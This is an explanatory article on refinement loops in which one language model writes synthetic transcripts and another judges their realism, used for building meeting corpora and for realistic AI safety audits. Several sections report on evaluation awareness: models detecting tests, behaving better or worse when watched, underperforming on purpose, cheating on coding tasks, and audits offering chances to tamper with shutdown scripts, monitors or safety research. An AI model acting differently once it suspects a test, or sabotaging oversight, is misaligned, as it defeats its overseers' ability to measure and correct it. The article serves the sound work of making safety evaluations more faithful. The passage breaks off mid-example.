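# Generating synthetic transcripts with a language model that judges their realism

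## What the loop is and why it is used

A synthetic transcript is a conversation, meeting or agent log that a language model has written, wholly or partly, to stand in for a real one. (An agent log records a model's work with tools such as a file editor or a web browser.) Researchers use synthetic transcripts as test material and training data, but for many purposes a transcript is of little use if it reads as if a model wrote it. One remedy is a refinement loop, in which one model, the generator, writes a draft and another, the discriminator, judges whether it looks real and gives reasons. The generator then uses those reasons to revise the draft.

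Suppose a developer wants a transcript of a half-hour planning meeting at a software company. In the first draft, everyone speaks in turn, every question gets an answer, and the chair closes by listing who will do what by Friday. The discriminator compares this draft with a record of a real meeting, picks the draft as the synthetic one, and gives the reason that it "ends with a tidy recap of tasks". The generator then rewrites the ending. In the new version, the chair starts on the list, somebody asks whether the room is free after eleven, two people leave for another call, and one task never gets an owner. In the next round, the discriminator may give a different reason, perhaps that nobody talks over anyone else.

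The meeting is invented, but its fault is common. In *OSynth*, a corpus of simulated office meetings, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) list the usual marks of a model-written meeting: a clean narrative arc, efficient handoffs between speakers, explicit recaps of action items, and almost no dropped threads. A tell is a feature like these that lets a discriminator or a person recognise a transcript as synthetic.

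### Scarce conversations and recognisable tests

Real conversations are often hard to get. Recordings of telephone fraud are an extreme case. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on such calls, cites legal and ethical limits on collecting or releasing them in nearly every jurisdiction. It builds on an earlier corpus whose makers published the synthetic parts but not the real recordings. Recordings of meetings are only slightly easier to get. The public collections that Porada and colleagues compare include 72 hours of academic meetings with anonymised speakers and 100 hours of product-design meetings, and the only very large collection consists of city council sessions. Synthetic meetings also let their makers fix in advance who decided what, so they can score a note-taking program against an exact answer.

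The other main use is testing AI models for bad behaviour. Much of this testing now uses automated audits, in which one model (the auditor) plays the user and the surrounding computer environment, and the model under test (the target) responds. Petri, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, works this way. The auditor receives a short description of what to test, called a seed instruction, and improvises the rest. Everything in the transcript except the target's replies is synthetic, and the audit is informative only if the target acts as it would with real users.

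That condition fails when the target notices that the scenario is staged. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test rather than in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats this awareness as a capability, separate from any propensity to act on it. Awareness can bias a test in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being observed, or behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose or exploit the fact that it is being tested to cheat.

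Current models are good at telling test transcripts from real ones. Across the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested, the area under the ROC curve ran from 0.76 to 0.89. This is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The difference can be much easier to detect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify full logs of its own work. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the logs from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The cues were mostly crude features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py".

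A model can be aware that it is being tested without saying so. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates verbalised awareness, where the model's written reasoning contains something like "this appears to be a test", from awareness that is absent from the reasoning and that researchers have to look for in the model's internal activations. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, therefore treat the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on awareness, and how well a model sorts tests from real use when asked as closer to an upper bound.

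Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* reviews earlier studies which found that verbalised awareness correlates with more refusals and inflated safety scores. This doesn't establish that awareness causes refusals, since a flagrantly harmful request might produce both the suspicion and the refusal. Steering experiments are stronger evidence, because compliance with harmful requests changed when researchers altered the model's internal representation of being in a test.

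A refinement loop can remove only some of the cues that reveal a test, because better dialogue does not help much when a model would hardly ever meet the situation outside a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as a fake-looking tool response, from awareness that comes from the task itself. They rebuilt the surroundings of a real coding assistant in detail and ran ordinary coding tasks in them. The best model they tried could tell the simulated logs from real ones only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. When the same surroundings included an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model still judged the logs to be more test-like than real use.

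### The loop, step by step

Stripped of its variations, the procedure is short.

1. The generator writes a draft from the specification, which is the instruction that states what the transcript must contain or test. (A Petri seed instruction is a specification.)
2. The discriminator reads the draft, often next to a reference transcript, meaning a real one for comparison, and returns a score and reasons.
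3. If the score passes a threshold, the loop accepts the draft and ends.
4. Otherwise the generator revises the draft with the reasons in view, and the loop goes back to step 2.
5. After a maximum number of rounds the loop ends, whatever the score.

The loop can use a comparison instead of a numeric threshold to decide when to stop. In the OSynth loop, the discriminator compares the draft with an excerpt from a real meeting. The loop ends when the discriminator picks the draft as the real one, or after five rounds. Repeating such comparisons against many real transcripts gives the realism win rate, the share of pairings in which the discriminator picks the synthetic transcript as more realistic. At 50%, the discriminator picks synthetic and real transcripts equally often.

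The loop can also work on single actions instead of whole transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) includes a prompted classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends any that look implausible back for rewriting before the target sees them. Ahlqvist and colleagues also work one action at a time, but they run a fixed number of rounds instead of using a threshold. After each round, they keep whichever version a second copy of the target model judges to be more like real use.

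Step 3 checks only realism, so a draft can depart from the specification that guided it and still be accepted, unless the designer has the discriminator check for this too. *EMSDialog* (2026), which turns ambulance crews' written reports into spoken dialogue, includes such a check. Its checker looks at style (for instance, a patient should shout and resist rather than just be called "combative" by another speaker), but also at whether the dialogue covers the required medical concepts and follows the planned order of topics. A finished transcript's adherence is the extent to which it follows its specification.

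### Two ancestors

The pairing of a generator with a discriminator comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced for images and other data. Their analogy was a contest between counterfeiters and police, in which each side's progress forces the other to improve. Both players are neural networks, and both learn. Write D(x) for the probability that the discriminator assigns to a sample x being real. The two networks then play a game over a single quantity:

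$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a low one. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum of the two terms and the generator to lower it.

Hold the generator fixed for a moment. Each possible sample x then contributes an amount of the form a log y + b log(1 − y), where a and b are the densities of x among real and generated samples and y is the discriminator's output. That expression peaks at y = a/(a + b), so the best possible discriminator is

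$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

D* equals 1/2 everywhere only when the two distributions match. Substituting D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. A generator that does as well as possible against the best discriminator therefore reproduces the real distribution exactly.

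To apply the formula to the planning meeting, suppose that 10% of real meetings and 60% of synthetic ones end with a recap, and that the discriminator has no other information. The best discriminator gives a meeting with a recap a score of 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14, and a meeting without one 0.90/1.30, or about 0.69. The generator can then raise its scores by never writing a recap, so that all its meetings score 0.69. But this changes which discriminator is best. Recaps now occur only in real meetings, so a meeting with a recap scores 1, while a meeting without one scores 0.90/1.90, or about 0.47. The generator can now raise its scores by adding recaps, and it has no incentive to change only when 10% of its meetings have them.

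The discriminator must keep changing to correct the generator. The convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that both networks have sufficient capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum each time the generator changes. They warn that a generator trained for too long against an unchanged discriminator loses its variety. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks explains that the generator does best against a fixed discriminator by always producing the single output that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Even when both networks learn, convergence is guaranteed only under idealised conditions, and the tutorial reports that real training runs often oscillate between one kind of sample and another without settling.

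The use of written feedback comes from a different line of work. In Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model generates an answer, writes feedback on it, and uses that feedback to refine it, repeating the process as many times as the user likes. The method involves no training. The OSynth loop adapts this pattern by having a model from another developer write the feedback. Ahlqvist and colleagues also follow the pattern, with a copy of the target model as the critic.

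So most current loops, including those that call themselves adversarial, have a generator and a discriminator like an adversarial network but work like Self-Refine. Their discriminator is a language model with a prompt and fixed weights. In the recap example, it would stay at the first stage and keep looking for recaps after the generator had stopped writing them. The equilibrium argument does not apply to such a loop. If a prompted discriminator picks the synthetic transcript half the time, then one model with one prompt could not tell real from synthetic in the samples it saw, and a different prompt might have done better.

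There are intermediate cases. Williams and colleagues alternated between improving the simulator's prompt and the discriminator's prompt for eight iterations to simulate the responses of software tools. Their discriminator therefore changed, but nothing ensured that it reached the optimum the proof requires. *DIAL* (2025) goes further and trains both models in alternation.

### Three meanings of "realism"

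Papers on these loops use "realism" for three properties that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a single transcript can pass for real. The second is whether a collection of transcripts matches the real distribution, with the right proportions of recaps, digressions and displays of bad temper. The third is whether a model under test behaves as it would in real use.

The discriminator in a loop scores how real each transcript seems on its own, so transcripts that all pass may still differ from real ones as a set. For example, a thousand synthetic meetings without a recap may each pass, though about a hundred of a thousand real meetings would include one. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap between synthetic conversations and public transcripts of online counselling. The synthetic conversations were close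 to the real ones in structure and in how much people disclosed overall, but as a set they contained too much about diagnoses and the severity of depression, too little ordinary biography, and less varied emotions.

Genuine transcripts do not always pass as realistic either. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real transcripts, and it consistently ranked conversations with harmful requests as less realistic. A loop that keeps only what such a discriminator accepts would probably discard transcripts that resemble unusual real use, which are the interesting ones for safety testing.

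Behaviour has to be measured separately, which Williams and colleagues did by predicting how often a new model would misbehave and then counting the cases after its release. Their method starts from real conversations and regenerates only the next reply, so much less of the transcript is invented than in an audit. Across 60 pairings of a type of misbehaviour with a model release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 predicted and 35.2 observed.

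More realistic audits may not change how the target behaves. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the target cheated on its programming tasks about as often as before. The target may never have been acting on suspicion in these scenarios. Or the audits may still have been too recognisable, since the judge picked them out in about two-thirds of pairings, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain which situation it is in. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that behaviour changed as realism rose, with three targets misbehaving more and GPT-5.5 less. But their more realistic audits were also longer, more gradual and less blunt, so the targets were responding to these differences as well as to the added realism.

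If the synthetic conversations had exactly the same distribution as real ones, no discriminator could do better than chance, and a target would respond to them just as it responds to users. Safety tests cannot aim for an exact match because they need to find rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million. An auditor therefore has to stage the rare situation on purpose and still make it realistic.

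## How a discriminator scores realism

A discriminator can rate a transcript's realism on a scale, estimate the probability that it is real, choose between it and a real one, or try to pick it out of a group of real ones. The format matters because the same model can reach opposite verdicts on the same transcript when the question changes.

### Scoring one transcript at a time

The simplest score is a rating. Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a complete transcript and asked it to rate whether the transcript's main purpose was to help a real user or to test the AI, from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). A rating takes one call to the model and needs no reference transcript, and a loop can compare it directly with a threshold.

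The ratings were much coarser than the scale allows. Sonnet 4.5's ratings of real transcripts clustered at the two extremes, and its ratings of audits fell on just a few values. This is a problem when a generator revises a draft in a loop. If the draft of a planning meeting has three tells, for example, the rating might stay at 1 until the generator has removed all of them, then jump to 9, so the generator gets no sign that its first two repairs helped. Sonnet 4.5 also confidently scored some real sessions from Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) as tests.

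Souly and colleagues loaded the transcript into the model's context as if the model had just taken part in the conversation, rather than presenting it as a document. They then asked the model whether the conversation had been an evaluation. This brings the discriminator closer to the position of a target. Because a suspicious model also answers "yes" to real sessions, the researchers compared the share of "yes" answers for simulated and real sessions. The shares were similar on ordinary coding tasks.

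A question with two possible answers can still give a graded score. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of one), it computes a probability for every token it could write. In one version of their method, Ahlqvist and colleagues asked for a single letter, A for an audit or D for deployment (real use), and read off the log probabilities ℓ_A and ℓ_D of the two letters. The implied probability that the transcript is real is

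$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{e^{\ell_D}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_D}}$$

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.90 and D a probability of 0.06, with the rest spread over other tokens. The score is 0.06/0.96, or about 0.06. If a revision changes the two probabilities to 0.80 and 0.15, the score rises to about 0.16, which shows an improvement even though A is still the most likely answer.

This format requires access to the token probabilities, which some providers do not offer. The model also has to answer immediately, without reasoning first. Ahlqvist and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for the tells that make a model suspicious even when it hasn't been asked to look for them. The scores can also cluster near 0 or 1, where a difference such as 0.99991 versus 0.99873 is useful for ranking two drafts but confusing as feedback. They therefore ranked drafts by the exact scores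 and showed the generator only a rough band. The method does not calibrate the scores, so a score of 0.9 does not guarantee that nine in ten such transcripts are real.

A model can also write down its probability. Ahlqvist and colleagues asked for at least seven decimal places and told the model to avoid habitual answers such as 0.5 and 0.9. Written probabilities worked about as well as the alternatives for choosing between drafts. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target and four rounds of refinement, the realism win rate rose from 12% to 29% when drafts were chosen by token probabilities, 30% by paired comparisons, and 37% by written probabilities. A longer prompt that described what makes a transcript realistic worked no better than a short one that left this to the model.

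### The realism win rate

In the paired format, the discriminator reads a synthetic transcript and a real one and judges which is more realistic. Kissane and colleagues told the discriminator that one transcript came from a test and the other from a real user, and repeated the comparison with 25 or 30 real transcripts. Each comparison gives only a win or a loss, so the score is the average across comparisons.

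Let s be the synthetic transcript and r₁, …, r_N the real ones. Each pair can appear in two orders. Write a_i = 1 if s wins against r_i when s comes first, and b_i = 1 if it wins when it comes second; otherwise each is 0. The realism win rate, balanced for order, is

$$W(s) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i + b_i\right)$$

The rate for a collection of synthetic transcripts is the mean of W(s) over the collection.

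For example, the discriminator compares the synthetic planning meeting from earlier with five real meetings, once in each order. When the synthetic meeting comes first, it wins only against meeting 1. When it comes second, it wins against meetings 1, 2 and 3. Its win rate is (1 + 3)/10, or 40%. The discriminator is consistent on three of the five pairs, choosing the synthetic meeting in one and the real meeting in two. In the other two pairs, it chooses whichever transcript comes second.

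If synthetic and real transcripts had the same distribution, swapping the labels "synthetic" and "real" would change nothing the discriminator could see, so each label would win 50% of the time. This holds for any discriminator if the orders are balanced, and otherwise only for one with no preference for a position. However, a rate of 50% doesn't prove that the transcripts are indistinguishable. With balanced orders, a discriminator that always picked the second transcript would also produce exactly 50%, however crude the synthetic transcripts were.

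A win rate well above 50% points to a fault in the discriminator. Ahlqvist and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as both target and discriminator, and found that unrefined Petri audits won 66% of their pairings with real transcripts. Haiku was right only 34% of the time, so reversing its answers would have made it right 66% of the time. It detected some difference between the audits and real use but mistook that difference for a sign of realism. Refinement raised the win rate to 83%, even further from the 50% that a perfect imitation would get. On the same measure, the win rate of unrefined audits was 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7.

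Some of Haiku's errors may come from the real transcripts in the comparison. Half of them were from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and researchers had selected these because the user was asking for something harmful or was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. Ahlqvist and colleagues also had the auditor re-create 50 ordinary coding sessions from the user's first message, and compared each result with all 50 real sessions. Haiku's rate was then 46.9%. That looks like near-perfect realism until one sees the 14.1% that Opus 4.8 gave in the same test. (Each model judged audits of itself, so the transcripts were not identical.)

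The choice of reference can change the rate even when the synthetic transcripts stay the same. With Sonnet 4.6, unrefined re-creations won 31.3% of comparisons with all 50 sessions. Even the better of two methods for making audits more realistic stayed below 20% when each re-creation was compared only with the session it was based on. When both transcripts begin with the same request, the discriminator cannot be misled by one task sounding odder than the other, and it has only the replies and tool results to compare.

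One direct way to calibrate the measure is to compare real transcripts with other real transcripts. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, let an auditor take over real coding sessions partway through. They first compared ten untouched sessions with 30 other real ones, and the untouched sessions won 43%. Audits that continued those ten sessions won 42%, while audits that Petri built from scratch won 29%. The right baseline for the continued audits is therefore 43% rather than the theoretical 50%. Most of the variation in win rates was between sessions, so with only ten sessions, a baseline somewhat off 50% is unsurprising. The 42% and 43% are close partly because each continued audit contains the opening of the real session.

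### Picking the synthetic transcript out of many

The fourth format extends the pair to a group of N transcripts, and the discriminator has to find the one that is synthetic. A random guess is right one time in N, so a larger group makes the task harder. This should help when a strong discriminator identifies the synthetic transcript in nearly every pair. Kissane and colleagues tried this format and dropped it for two reasons.

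One problem was the length of coding agents' logs. A group of them often exceeded the model's context window or used up the researchers' quota for submitting text.

The discriminator could also find the synthetic transcript without recognising anything synthetic about it. The real transcripts came from narrow sources and resembled one another, so it could look for the odd one out. In tests for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user), its reasoning included the fact that the audit was much longer than the WildChat conversations around it. Length is a weak sign of whether a conversation is a test, since many tests have only one turn and many real chats are long. Showing the discriminator a pair, with only one real transcript, makes this shortcut harder because one transcript doesn't show what the rest of its collection looks like.

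### Real transcripts that look like tests

Kissane and colleagues checked the win rate against two other measures on the same audits: the 0 to 10 rating and how often the target remarked that it was being tested. All three improved when the auditor worked from real code and prompts. The win rate also varied more smoothly from one transcript to the next, which makes it easier to see whether a change has helped. Some of that smoothness comes from averaging dozens of verdicts, whereas a rating is a single verdict, and it doesn't show that the verdicts are more accurate.

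In their other check, already described, Sonnet 4.5 compared real transcripts with each other. The set contained ten Claude Code sessions, ten WildChat conversations with harmful requests, and ten in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. Every pair has one winner, so the average win rate over the whole set is always 50%, and only differences between the groups are informative. Sonnet 4.5 ranked the coding sessions most realistic, the unusual or vulnerable situations second, and the harmful requests lowest.

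A transcript about a harmful request should therefore not have to win 50% of its comparisons. If real harmful conversations win 25% of their comparisons with a mixed set, a synthetic harmful conversation that also wins 25% is as convincing as a real one. The easiest way to raise its score further would be to make the request less harmful.

Models rarely make the same mistake when they haven't been asked to judge realism, but it does happen. Kissane and colleagues sent the opening messages of real harmful WildChat conversations to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and about 1% of the replies contained a remark about being tested.

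A discriminator's reasons help distinguish useful suspicions from mistaken ones. A companion post, *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, sorts the reasons Sonnet 4.5 gave in tests for sycophancy. When it correctly identified an audit, it often cited harmful or sensitive content, an overly neat narrative arc, or a user who behaved unrealistically. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it still cited harmful content but rarely the other two. A generator should therefore fix neat arcs, but feedback about harmful content is mostly a distraction because the discriminator cites it for real and synthetic conversations alike.

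The score also depends on which part of the transcript is compared. In the same experiments, a tool that wrote more natural user messages raised the win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47%, but barely changed the win rate of whole transcripts.

Different models also make different mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro was less biased against harmful conversations than Sonnet 4.5. Kissane and colleagues tested two targets with each of two discriminators, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The discriminators differed greatly in how well they spotted audits, while the choice of target made no notable difference. That experiment used a single seed instruction and ten audits per target. Ahlqvist and colleagues later had GPT-5.5 judge audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge audits of GPT-5.5. Their improved audits still beat the unrefined ones under both discriminators, but the win rates and the ranking of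 the individual methods changed. Win rates are therefore better for comparing methods under one discriminator than for measuring how realistic a transcript is.

### The effect of order

In March and April 2026, as part of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), Menon tested how much the win rate depends on which transcript comes first. Menon used ten Petri audits and ten real technical conversations from WildChat, which a language model had picked for their similarity to the audits. In five of the audits, the target could tamper with a script that would shut it down, and in the other five, with a system that monitored it. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 served as discriminators. For each scenario, the five audits were compared with all ten real conversations, three times in each order, for a total of 300 comparisons.

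Both discriminators rated an audit as more realistic when it was shown second. With Sonnet 4.5, the win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher for audits shown second than for those shown first, depending on the scenario. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. The written reasoning changed too. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one audit "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it was shown first, and that the same audit "reflects a genuine research implementation with standard engineering practices" when it was shown second.

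The answer format may contribute to this. The model has to list the two transcripts' numbers from least to most realistic, so a model that habitually writes "0,1" would always favour the second. The change in the reasoning suggests that the format is not the only cause.

Balancing the order removes the advantage of either position, but position still affects the result. To see how, suppose that in a share q of pairs the discriminator simply picks the second transcript, and that in the remaining pairs it judges the content and picks the synthetic one with probability p. Then

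$$W_{\text{second}} = q + (1-q)p, \qquad W_{\text{first}} = (1-q)p, \qquad W_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{q}{2} + (1-q)p$$

The win rates in the two positions differ by q, and half of that difference remains in the balanced rate. With the order balanced, the audits in Menon's study won 28% to 45% of their pairs when Sonnet 4.5 judged them and 4.4% to 7% when Opus 4.5 did. Under this simple model, position alone accounts for 15 to 21 points of the Sonnet figures, or about half, and about 4 points of the Opus figures, or most of them. A discriminator that often decides by position makes synthetic transcripts look harder to distinguish from real ones than they are.

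Position effects of this size are common when language models compare texts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four models 1,200 pairs of summaries each, in both orders. The models contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. The study also considers an "Equal" option and distinguishes answering "Equal" in both orders from answering it in only one. A realism test could use this distinction to identify which pairs the discriminator finds indistinguishable and which it decides by position.

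Order effects may also explain an inconsistency that Ahlqvist and colleagues report. They compared standard Petri audits of Opus 4.7 with audits that ran the target inside the software of a real coding agent. Against matching real sessions, the standard audits did slightly better, at 15.8% to 13.6%. But when the two kinds of audit were compared directly, the discriminator preferred the ones run in the coding agent's software 59.2% of the time. They suggest that realism has several dimensions, and that which ones matter depends on which transcripts are being compared. However, in all 13 tasks where they found this contradiction, the standard audit had won against the real session in one order and lost in the other. A discriminator that chose between the standard audit and the real session by position would give the same result.

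Win rates also changed, especially for Opus 4.7, when Ahlqvist and colleagues moved the system prompt and tool definitions in each transcript from after the conversation to before it, but the ranking of the methods they were comparing stayed the same.

Researchers can measure a preference for a position because they can swap the transcripts. They cannot do the same with a preference for length or elaborate detail, which belongs to the transcript itself. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) treats the problem with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired contests, extended to include such preferences. In simplified form, the probability that s beats r is

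$$P(s \succ r) = \sigma\big(\theta_s - \theta_r + \beta(x_s - x_r) + \gamma z\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The θ terms are the qualities we want to measure, x is a visible feature such as length, and β is the judge's preference for that feature. The last term is for position, with z = 1 if s comes second and −1 if it comes first. Its coefficient, γ, can be measured by having the judge compare the pair in both orders. But a higher θ for s and a stronger preference for its length can produce the same verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that comparisons alone therefore cannot separate the two. Across the fifteen judges in that study, a preference for longer answers was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones, so it has to be tested for each judge.

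One remedy is to make the feature equal in both transcripts. Lim and Neo cut each audit and its source session to the same number of turns, and their win rates became 44% and 45%, almost as close as before.

### When ratings and pairs disagree

Menon also asked the two discriminators to rate each transcript on its own, from 0 to 10, three times. No synthetic transcript had a higher average than any real one, so synthetic transcripts would never win if the higher average decided each pair. When the discriminators compared pairs directly, with the order balanced, synthetic transcripts won at least 28% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and at least 4.4% with Opus 4.5.

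One interpretation is that comparing transcripts in pairs exaggerates their realism. The ratings separated real from synthetic transcripts perfectly, and the same models became less certain when a second transcript was present. The simple model of position above accounts for most of the difference with Opus 4.5, but only about half of it with Sonnet 4.5. A target in an audit also sees only its own conversation, so a single rating is closer to its situation. If this interpretation is right, the target may immediately recognise audits that have a 40% win rate.

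Alternatively, the ratings may exaggerate the difference. All the audits involved a shutdown or a monitoring system, while the real conversations were ordinary requests for technical help. A model that gives a low rating to anything alarming would separate the two groups perfectly without detecting any sign of fabrication. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 confidently rates some real transcripts as tests, so a low rating is poor evidence that a transcript is synthetic. The paired format has the same weakness in principle, since a transcript can be judged less realistic just because it is more alarming, but it at least makes the model compare the two directly.

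Results from Souly and colleagues lend some support to the second reading. Their single questions and paired comparisons agreed on ordinary coding tasks, but differences in the single verdicts became large when the simulated sessions offered a chance of sabotage. Their models and transcripts differed from Menon's, however, so this doesn't settle the matter. Testing both formats on real conversations with alarming content and synthetic ones without it could settle it. Menon leaves open which format better reflects the kind of evaluation awareness that matters.

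### Preference for text from the same family

The discriminator and the generator often come from the same developer, which could bias the scores if models favour text from their own family. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and most of it concerns judgements of quality rather than realism.

A judge's preference for answers from its own model family is weak evidence of bias, because those answers may be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical method to control for answer quality. GPT and Claude judges still gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects often looked small but were large enough to change rankings among models whose scores were all high. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, marked its own answers down.

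Other studies compare a judge's ratings with those of other judges. *UDA* (2025) reports that, on the Arena Hard question set, some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much smaller effects when large models judged smaller models from the same family. Gemma's win rate was 3.8 points higher with a Gemma judge than with the other judges, and Llama's was 2.6 points higher with a Llama judge, but Qwen's was 2.8 points lower with a Qwen judge.

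*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Self-preference could bias a judgement of realism in either direction. A discriminator might accept familiar phrasing as real because it seems natural, or reject it as typical of a language model.

The few results on realism itself do not show that discriminators strongly favour their own model family. In the crossed test by Kissane and colleagues, neither Sonnet 4.5 nor DeepSeek V3.2 judged transcripts notably differently when the target came from its own family. But Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor in every case, so the test could not show whether a discriminator favours its own family's user messages or tool results, which are the parts that a loop revises. Lim and Neo used one DeepSeek model as both auditor and discriminator. Of their three targets, the DeepSeek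 one had the lowest realism relative to the source sessions, about 3 points below the other two. They suspect a family effect, which in this case would have lowered the score of the discriminator's own family.

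## Refining a whole transcript

In Porada and colleagues' OSynth loop, Claude models write the meeting transcripts and a Gemini model judges them. They published both sets of prompts and then tested the transcripts on human readers, so the loop can serve as a complete example.

### From draft to accepted meeting

Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes a whole meeting from a specification of the attendees, how each one talks, the agenda, and the projects the meeting should advance. Before any judging, Sonnet rewrites the draft, using as a style guide an excerpt from a real meeting in AMI, a public collection of recorded product-design meetings. In the rewrite, Sonnet must have the speakers raise at least one topic and drop it, pull the conversation off its main subject for several turns, replace explanations with the shorthand of people who already know the project, and let the meeting trail off without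 a recap. Sonnet may split, merge or slightly reorder turns, but it may not add or remove speakers or discard key decisions.

Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the rewritten meeting alongside an AMI excerpt and has to pick out the synthetic one. It also writes up to 500 characters of reasons and chooses tags from a fixed list of eight structural tells:

- a clean narrative arc
- no dropped threads
- explicit action items
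- interruptions that cost nothing
- a banned trope
- expository dialogue, in which people tell each other what they already know
- speakers who keep neatly to their roles
- a clean ending

An interruption has a consequence if, for example, the speaker never gets back to the point. The banned tropes are clichés of model-written meetings, such as a participant on mute, a pet, a delivery at the door, or a closing recap.

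If Gemini mistakes the real excerpt for the synthetic one, the loop accepts the draft. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.7 receives Gemini's reasons and tags, along with a real excerpt, and revises the draft. In every round, Opus also works through a checklist, regardless of Gemini's tags. The meeting must leave its main topic for four or more turns at least once, somebody must talk past somebody else, at least one speaker must abandon a clause midway, and the ending must drift into logistics. Finally, Opus must find the most synthetic-looking feature of its own revision and fix it. The new version goes back to Gemini, for up to five rounds.

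The checklist and the tags largely overlap, so the generator has most of the discriminator's criteria from the start. This probably means fewer rounds, but it also narrows the search for faults. For example, no tag describes the fault if everyone in the planning meeting is equally patient and articulate.

### Shortcuts

A discriminator can correctly identify a synthetic transcript for reasons that don't help the generator improve it. If the draft has 300 lines and the real excerpt has 80, the discriminator can tell them apart by length alone, and rewriting the dialogue won't change that. Porada and colleagues therefore trim the draft to the same number of lines as the excerpt for each comparison, but Gemini then can't detect signs that the draft is synthetic in the lines they cut.

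Names are another giveaway, because a language model chooses different names from those in a real collection. The loop therefore replaces the speaker labels in both transcripts with "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. It doesn't replace names mentioned in the conversation, so those could still be a clue.

The loop also randomises which transcript comes first, separately for each meeting and round. This stops any preference the judge has for one position from always helping the same side. But each round makes only one comparison, in one order, so a draft can still pass or fail because of its position.

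The fourth shortcut is surface speech. Real transcripts are full of stutters and half-finished words, while the draft at this stage is clean written dialogue because a later step adds the hesitations. Porada and colleagues tell Gemini to ignore such details, along with transcription errors, and tell Opus not to add them. These instructions are weaker protection than trimming or relabelling because the difference is still in the text. Gemini might reach its verdict because only one transcript has stutters, then list structural tells to justify it. Opus would then repair faults that had little to do with the verdict. It would be safer to also remove the stutters from the real excerpt.

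Using Gemini as the discriminator also avoids a problem with Claude, which accepted drafts that still had obvious tells when used in that role. But AMI has been public for about twenty years, and Porada and colleagues note that its transcripts may be in the training data of current models. If Gemini recognises an AMI passage, it can identify the real transcript without judging how realistic either one is. That would make it harder to fool, but its reasons would be less reliable as advice.

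### A passage in revision

Suppose that after the first rewrite, the planning meeting still contains this invented passage about a supplier who is late sending test keys. Ines explains that the payments work, which the whole team has been doing since March, cannot continue without the keys. Tom says, "Sorry, I was on mute," and offers to call the supplier by Friday. Ines thanks him and confirms that Tom will call by Friday.

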